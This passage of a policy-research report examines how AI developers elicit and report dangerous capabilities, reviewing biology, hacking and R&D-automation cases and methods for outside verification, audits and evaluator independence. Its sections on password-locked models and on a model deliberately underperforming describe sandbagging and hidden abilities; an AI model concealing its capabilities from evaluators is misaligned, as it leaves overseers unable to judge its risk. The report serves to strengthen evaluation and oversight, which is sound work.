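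Stein-Perlman found the same problem in reports from the following spring. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat experts on three of four biology tests. The company said its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help, but did not explain how it knew they had not yet reached that point. Google DeepMind published six multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing them with human scores. Anthropic judged Claude Sonnet 4 below its threshold but did not explain what most of its limits on individual tests meant, and Stein-Perlman called two of the limits absurd.

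An earlier trial with Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows how hard such limits can be to interpret. Anthropic gave volunteers 12 hours to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with the internet alone and some with the model as well. Its threat analysis suggested that a fivefold improvement would mean significant additional risk. But the groups without the model averaged 24% and 27%, so a fivefold improvement would have required a score above 100%. Anthropic also had a lower limit of 2.8 times, which a group could reach by scoring about 76%. Volunteers with the model scored about 2.1 times as high as those without it, which was below that limit, so the trial provided some evidence for the company's conclusion.

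Readers who commented on Stein-Perlman's review disagreed about how much this matters. One defended very high thresholds, arguing that short tests do not require the long memory or continual learning that real work does. Another thought the companies' hacking scores plainly reflected weak elicitation, and said that Claude Sonnet 4 had already found previously unknown vulnerabilities. A third asked who gets to decide what counts as a good test. None of the commenters claimed to be replying for a company.

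The companies soon changed their position for other models. By August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all accepted that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities, and relied on safeguards. This made the dispute less important, because a company that assumes its model is dangerous no longer has to explain why a model with a high score is safe. The change does not prove that the earlier models had dangerous abilities. METR mentions that o3 scored below experts on a newer test, TroubleshootingBench, which gives some support to OpenAI's judgement of that model.

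### Anthropic's staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6

In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, and any less capable Anthropic model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Its evidence included a survey on how people inside the company used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found the evidence inadequate.

METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Earlier METR research had also found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters more when the sample is small. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

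Much of the other evidence was not public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists Anthropic's internal research tests and its monitoring for signs of faster progress, both of which the company only summarised. METR had seen some of this material through other work with Anthropic.

Anthropic planned to revise its report in response, and METR wrote its updated review to cover the expected changes. METR still directs readers to the original review because it assesses the report as Anthropic first submitted it.

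METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. Anthropic, like Meta, seems to have been right about its model without providing enough evidence. METR's objection was not about weak elicitation, and a better scaffold would not have improved the survey.

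### GPT-6 Astra and the "Critical" rating

OpenAI's most serious rating so far has held up fairly well against outside tests. Before it released GPT-6 Astra, the company announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a broad goal.

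AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test close to the second of these. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, reviewed its security design and planted no route for an attacker to find. It switched off the hacking safeguards so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs.

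In its blog post *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI says the test result supports OpenAI's rating for both models. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated only High, never succeeded, so the test divided the models in the same way as OpenAI's ratings. However, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended.

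*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that the model solved all of the firm's individual tasks in simulating network attacks and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 94% of the first kind and 85% of the second. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. But the firm saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and OpenAI's definition of Critical requires one.

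These findings are compatible if the targets differed in difficulty. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra was barely better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading detection, scoring 52% against 51%. A model that is weak at evading detection would do better against a network without defenders, such as AISI's. AISI's result is still better evidence of what the model can do, because Irregular's failures might reflect a limited budget or an unsuitable scaffold.

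Neither result shows what an ordinary customer could achieve. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards are much harder to get around than GPT-5.6 Sol's were.

### Which faults recur

The table counts the main faults that critics raised in these seven cases: o1-preview, Meta's hacking tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gpt-oss, the biology reports of spring 2025, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

| Fault | Type of complaint | Cases |
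|---|---|---|
| Tools or a scaffold that held the model back | Elicitation | 3: o1-preview, Meta, and probably Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Only one attempt counted | Elicitation | 1: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though OpenAI and Google DeepMind did the same in some tests |
| A weaker version tested than the one released | Elicitation | 1: o1-preview |
| Fine-tuning data poorly matched to the test | Elicitation | 1: gpt-oss, corrected before release |
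| No clear account of which result would be dangerous | Interpretation | 3: o1-preview, gpt-oss and the 2025 biology reports |
| Too few trials or survey answers for the conclusion | Interpretation | 2: Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6 |

Developers have been more willing to improve their elicitation than to disclose their thresholds. OpenAI adopted all of METR's urgent advice on fine-tuning gpt-oss but kept the criteria for its High rating private. This may be because improving a test only takes a company some time, while publishing a threshold limits what it can decide later.

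The counts do not show how common these faults are across the industry. Stein-Perlman describes his examples of bad elicitation as cherry-picked, and companies that publish more detail give critics more to examine.

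## Can anyone outside the company verify that elicitation was good?

An outsider can show that a developer's elicitation fell short by getting a higher score from the same model on the same tasks. But an equal or lower score doesn't show that the elicitation was good, because both teams may have missed the same ability.

### Why a higher score proves more

If a developer reports 30% on 100 hacking tasks and an outside team gets 45%, the model can evidently do more than the developer reported. If the outside team gets 25% instead, the developer learns only that it did better than that team.

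*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as possessing a capability if some "reasonable" prompt makes it perform the task well. A prompt is reasonable if it does not itself supply the skill. For a test of translating French words, a prompt could ask the model to imitate a professional translator but could not include a French–English dictionary. Showing that a model lacks a capability would therefore mean ruling out every reasonable prompt.

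A higher score from an outside team still needs checking. With one attempt at each of 100 tasks, the gap between scores of 30% and 45% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 28 points. The team must have used the same version of the model, and it should check that the model did not cheat. If the team fine-tuned the model on similar tasks, it may have taught it something new.

An equal score can also be informative if the teams compare which tasks they solved. If each team solves 30 tasks but only 20 are the same, together they have shown that the model can solve at least 40. Some of that gain would probably appear if the developer ran its own test twice, since models do not succeed on the same tasks every time. The outsider should therefore compare the combined total with the number of tasks solved across two runs of the developer's set-up.

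### Repeating the developer's test

To repeat a test, an outsider needs the developer's tasks, scaffold and settings, and the exact version of the model. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the outsider must be able to keep using that version after the developer has replaced it. The public product is a poor substitute, because its safeguards can hide what the model can do and its usage limits may not allow enough attempts for a reliable result.

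A successful repeat is good evidence that the developer reported its result accurately and did not select convenient runs, but it is no evidence that the set-up was good. If the developer capped each attempt at 2 million tokens, a faithful repeat will use the same cap and produce about the same low score.

The outsider can learn more by first confirming the original score and then changing one setting at a time. If raising the cap to 10 million tokens lifts the score from 30% to 40%, the original cap was probably too low. A higher score from an entirely different scaffold would also reveal a shortfall, but the cause would be harder to identify.

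### A second team that tries to win

In competitive elicitation, a second team tries to beat the developer's score by any legitimate method. The team needs skilled people, plenty of computing power and a reason to try hard. A prize for a higher score gives the team an incentive opposite to the developer's.

*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) describes an attempt to elicit AI capabilities through public hacking competitions. The organisers opened AI tracks at one event with 400 teams and another with 8,000. AI teams finished in the top 5% at the first and the top 10% at the second. The prizes totalled $7,500. The organisers propose using such "elicitation bounties" alongside developers' own tests.

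The results show that outsiders can elicit strong performance cheaply, but not that any developer had under-elicited its model, because the competitions did not repeat a developer's test. The approach also works much better for testing some dangers than others. A company could hardly give thousands of strangers an unreleased helpful-only model, or offer a public prize for getting it to help with a biological weapon. It would need a small, vetted team for those tests.

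If nobody beats the developer's score, how much that shows depends on who tried and for how long. It is fairly good evidence that no easy improvement exists if a strong team worked for a month with a large prize at stake, but not if a small prize attracted only three students for a weekend.

### What five random samples can show

An outsider who cannot run the model can still read transcripts of the developer's tests. A signatory of the Code of Practice must give the AI Office at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. Suppose that tool errors spoiled 5% of the runs. The chance that none of the five samples contains such an error is

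0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77,

or 77%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, a reviewer needs the smallest n for which 0.95ⁿ is no more than 0.05, which is 59.

| Share of runs spoiled | Chance that five samples miss the fault | Samples needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 5% | 77% | 59 |
| 10% | 59% | 29 |
| 20% | 33% | 14 |
| 50% | 3% | 5 |

These figures assume a large number of runs. If there were only 100 runs and errors spoiled five of them, 45 samples would be enough.

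Five samples are therefore useful mainly for finding very common faults. They have a 95% chance of revealing a fault only if it affects at least 45% of runs. Rare faults matter less, since errors in 5% of runs can lower the score by at most five percentage points. But a fault in 20% of runs could easily move a model across a capability threshold, and five samples would miss it about a third of the time.

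The AI Office can ask for more random samples, and it could read far fewer runs if it also asked for samples of failures. Suppose the model failed 40% of runs, and the 5% of runs that were spoiled were all among them. One failure in eight would then be spoiled, so a random sample of 23 failures would have the same 95% chance of including at least one spoiled run as a random sample of 59 from all runs.

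The arithmetic also depends on the samples being random. If the developer draws them, the reviewer has to trust its selection, so it would be safer for the reviewer to pick run numbers from a complete list. Some faults also do not appear in any transcript. A reader can see that a tool crashed or that a run reached its token cap, but not that a scaffold nobody tried would have solved the task.

### Reviewing the process and the budget

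A reviewer can also examine how the developer elicited the model's capabilities. This requires records of the methods the team tried, the computation and staff time it used, how the score changed, and why the team stopped. From these, the reviewer can find out whether the team ignored an obvious method or ran out of time. The reviewer can also find some evidence that elicitation was good, for example if several different methods had stopped raising the score.

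The company writes most of these records, so a reviewer needs ways to check them. Brundage and colleagues suggest interviewing staff about how they make decisions in practice, sampling logs at random and comparing public documents with private ones. At the higher audit levels they propose, auditors would also track how the company uses its computing power. If a company refuses access without an adequate reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference. For elicitation, that could mean treating an undisclosed token budget as inadequate.

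Even honest and complete records may not be enough to verify that elicitation was good. A team could try 30 prompts and two scaffolds, document everything and still miss the one tool the model needed. The reviewer has to know enough about elicitation to notice what the team didn't try, which is much harder than checking the work it recorded.

### Testing the testers

None of these methods shows how much ability there was to find. METR suggests testing elicitation teams on password-locked models, which avoid this problem because each has a known hidden ability.

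Greenblatt and colleagues created such models in 2024 by training them to imitate a much weaker model whenever the prompt lacked the password. They then tried to reach the full score without the password. They tested several models with about 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, on programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining errors in code.

Fine-tuning worked well when the researchers had good examples. On tasks that called for long answers, a single correct example often recovered most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Training on one subject often recovered performance in others too. But examples from a weaker model recovered less, however many the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues thought this weakened the conclusions Anthropic could draw from its 2024 tests of Claude 3, because it had fine-tuned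 the model on examples from an earlier version.

When the researchers had no good examples, they could sometimes use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and learns from the successful ones. This recovered most of the hidden programming ability. It worked less well in mathematics, where the model's visible performance was so poor that it rarely produced a correct answer to learn from.

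Taylor and colleagues ran a more realistic exercise in 2025. A team of three or four people received five models and had to work out which ones had a hidden ability. In the first 160 person-hours, when they could not train the models, they judged only one of the five correctly. They then had another 80 person-hours, in which they could train the models on up to 16 examples from a stronger model. Training on one correct example of the test task restored full performance in every model that had a hidden ability, whereas prompting had been unreliable.

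Training also improved some of the other models, so the team still judged only two of the five correctly. This is a serious problem for finding out whether an ability was hidden, but a smaller one for measuring how capable a model is. Unless the training taught the model something new, the higher score is more relevant to its capability whether or not the ability was hidden.

Both studies probably make elicitation look easier than it would be on the most capable models, for which no stronger model exists to supply examples. Human experts could write the examples, but only for tasks they can do themselves. Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that abilities may be hidden in more complicated ways than behind a password. In a small experiment, they needed two to four times as much data to recover an ability if it had been hidden from the start of training. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for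 Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) points out that success on a test model whose hidden ability is easy to recover is weak evidence that the method would work elsewhere.

Passing such an exam shows that a team can elicit a model well, but not that it did so with the model the company is about to release. A team might practise on the test model for a month and then get three days with the real one. If the real model deliberately underperformed, the team could not rely on any of the five methods to reveal the model's full ability.

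The methods work best together, as the hypothetical hacking test illustrates. The model solved 30 of 100 tasks, refused 12 and reached a cap of 2 million tokens on 25.

| Method | What an outsider would probably find | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the test | A score near 30%, so the report was accurate | Whether a better set-up would raise the score |
| Competitive elicitation | A higher score with fewer refusals and more tokens | How much further the score could rise |
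| Five random samples | At least one refusal or unfinished run, with a 91% chance | How many of those tasks the model could have solved |
| Review of process and budget | The low cap and the lack of a helpful-only model | How many points these choices cost |
| Model with a known hidden ability | Whether the team can recover an ability it has not seen | Whether it made the same effort on this model |

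A sensible reviewer would read the records first and would find the token cap within an hour. The reviewer could then ask a second team to rerun the 37 affected tasks, instead of paying it to start from scratch.

### Making the developer justify its elicitation

If outsiders cannot prove that elicitation was adequate, a regulator could make the developer argue that it was. Barnett and Thiergart propose this for all the assumptions behind safety tests. Developers would publish their justifications, except for details that might help an attacker, and outside experts would review them.

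For high-risk systems, Barnett and Thiergart want development to stop unless the reviewers judge that the assumptions hold "with very high probability". A developer could still run tests whose assumptions it cannot justify, but could not use the results to argue that its model is safe.

Barnett and Thiergart think a developer may be able to justify its elicitation when the danger is human misuse. Its testers can use fine-tuning and a model without safety training, while the public gets only monitored access, so the testers have an advantage over the people they are imitating. Justifying elicitation is much harder when the model might cause harm on its own. Because there is no human attacker to outdo, the testers have to get close to the limit of what the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart do not see how anyone could currently justify a claim to have done so.

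Under the proposal, the company in the invented test would have to defend a claim such as "no realistic attacker could raise this score above 50%". The experts could reject that claim because of the refusals and the token cap, without running the model themselves. This is the proposal's main strength, since the company has the staff and access to produce the missing evidence.

The proposal is less convincing on what should happen next. If no developer can justify its elicitation for autonomous models, a strict regulator would have to stop all high-risk development that depends on such tests. Some people would welcome that, but a government that didn't would be under pressure to accept weak justifications. The experts would still need some idea of how much evidence is enough.

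### Levels of auditing

Other proposals grade how much an outsider can check. Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of a whole company. The table shows the parts most relevant to elicitation, with the group's January 2026 estimates of cost and readiness.

| Level | Length and access | What the auditor can detect | Rough cost | Expected readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
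| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of the model | Dangerous abilities that standard methods reveal | $300,000–600,000 | Already possible |
| AAL-2 | At least several months; partial access to internals, removable safeguards, sample logs and staff interviews | Careless practice and selective reporting, partly by repeating some of the company's tests | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
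| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to models and relevant records | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; full access and checks on hardware | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. But they say an AAL-1 audit cannot detect capabilities that only sophisticated elicitation would reveal. A developer could therefore pass one despite weak elicitation, the problem that elicitation rules are meant to prevent. The label is still useful if readers know this, because it should stop them from treating a three-week audit as proof that the model lacks an ability.

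An AAL-2 audit would be much more informative, especially if the auditors improved the company's tests as well as repeating them. But they would still have to assume that the parts they sampled were typical and that the company was not deceiving them.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues propose a narrower scale, with three levels of access for evaluators who test for dangerous capabilities. The lowest level lets evaluators query the model and gives them minimal information about it. The middle level adds some access to the model's internals and substantial information, and the highest gives full access. They link these levels to the Code's terms "best practice", "state of the art" and "more innovative" processes.

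This does not fully fit the Code's elicitation clause. The researchers treat the ability to fine-tune a model as part of full access, which they place beyond the state of the art. The Code, however, gives fine-tuning as an example of how to reach state-of-the-art elicitation, and it requires outside evaluations to meet the same standards as internal ones. An evaluator who can only send prompts may therefore have too little access to meet the elicitation standard, even for a model that would count as low risk on the scale.

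Embedded assessments, which the AI Office plans to discuss at a workshop, would place evaluators inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes it easier to follow up unexpected findings and examine sensitive systems securely.

The first two embedded assessments did not examine elicitation. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks examining Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents. METR and Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident, but they could not query the model involved. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend a minimum programme that covers monitoring, security controls and alignment, so a company could follow it without letting outsiders examine its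 capability tests.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluator?

An evaluator can please a client by stopping the tests early, without falsifying anything. Conflicts of interest are therefore especially hard to detect in elicitation, where a low score may look like an honest failure to find more capability.

In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) object that the company controls the terms whether it pays its evaluators or only invites them. Payment can create a conflict of interest, and unpaid evaluators may still face limits on what they can report. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets access to their models, and that researchers who probe them without an invitation may lose that access or face legal threats.

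Readers usually cannot tell how serious the conflict is. Staufer and colleagues found that 17 of the 20 evaluation reports they examined gave no information about how the evaluators were chosen or paid.

Brundage and colleagues say an auditor's payment should never depend on the result, but they don't think this is enough, because the auditor may still hope for more work. They would also limit the share of an auditor's revenue that comes from any one client. Financial auditors often use a limit of 10% or 15%, though this may be too strict for a field with so few clients. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay.

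If someone other than the company paid the evaluators, that would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but the evaluators would still need the company's cooperation and enough money to do the work properly. If a public body paid for only a few days of testing, the elicitation would be poor even though the evaluators were independent.

Governments have begun to set standards for independence. In September 2026, California passed SB 813, which lets the state designate verification organisations that show expertise, independence and documented methods. The law does not require any developer to hire one. Neither a designation nor the European Commission's planned scores for evaluators would show whether an evaluator had elicited a particular model well.

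Control over publication matters as well. Charnock, Williams and colleagues would let a company remove sensitive information from a report but not findings it dislikes, and would have the evaluators state whether the cuts affect their conclusions. Under the Code, as reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, a signatory can also have its outside evaluators describe their access and resources directly to the AI Office, so an evaluator who had four days and a tight usage cap could report this without going through the company.

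### Confidentiality

Companies have good reasons to limit access. An evaluator with a helpful-only model could misuse it or leak what it produces. Detailed outputs can reveal something about a model's size and design. An evaluator who works for several companies might also unintentionally carry one company's methods to another.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, screened staff and secure rooms for reading documents. Technical methods could also let evaluators run tests without seeing the model itself. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and AISI have tried one such system, but only with small models that were not in commercial use.

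Evaluators also have secrets, especially their test questions, so the Code forbids signatories from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of outside tests without the evaluators' permission.

Confidentiality is a good reason to show sensitive details only to a trusted third party, as Reed and colleagues suggested. But it hardly justifies hiding a token budget or the number of attempts, since neither would help an attacker much.

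### Too little time with an unfamiliar model

Outside evaluators often have less time than the Code's example of 20 business days. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues report that AISI and Apollo Research each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Another developer reports in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) that it gave an evaluator three to five weeks of continuous access, with higher usage limits than customers get.

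Giving outside evaluators more time takes up staff hours at the company and may delay a release. But a short test is likely to produce an uninformative result, a score no higher than the developer's. The company can then cite that score as independent confirmation, even if the evaluators spent most of the week getting their tools to work.

Developers can also fairly object that outsiders do not know their models well enough. The company's staff may have used a model for months and know which prompts and tools suit it. If an outside team gets a lower score from the model than the developer did, the team's unfamiliarity with it is often the most likely explanation.

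Outsiders' weaker knowledge of the model is a reason to distrust their low scores, but not their high ones. If an outsider gets a higher score than the developer despite this disadvantage, that is particularly strong evidence that the developer under-elicited the model. Outsiders may also try methods that the company's staff have stopped considering.

The developer can reduce the disadvantage by handing over its best scaffold, its prompts and a list of what failed, so that the outside team can start where the developer stopped. The team might copy the developer's blind spots, so a few members could start from scratch and compare results with the rest halfway through.
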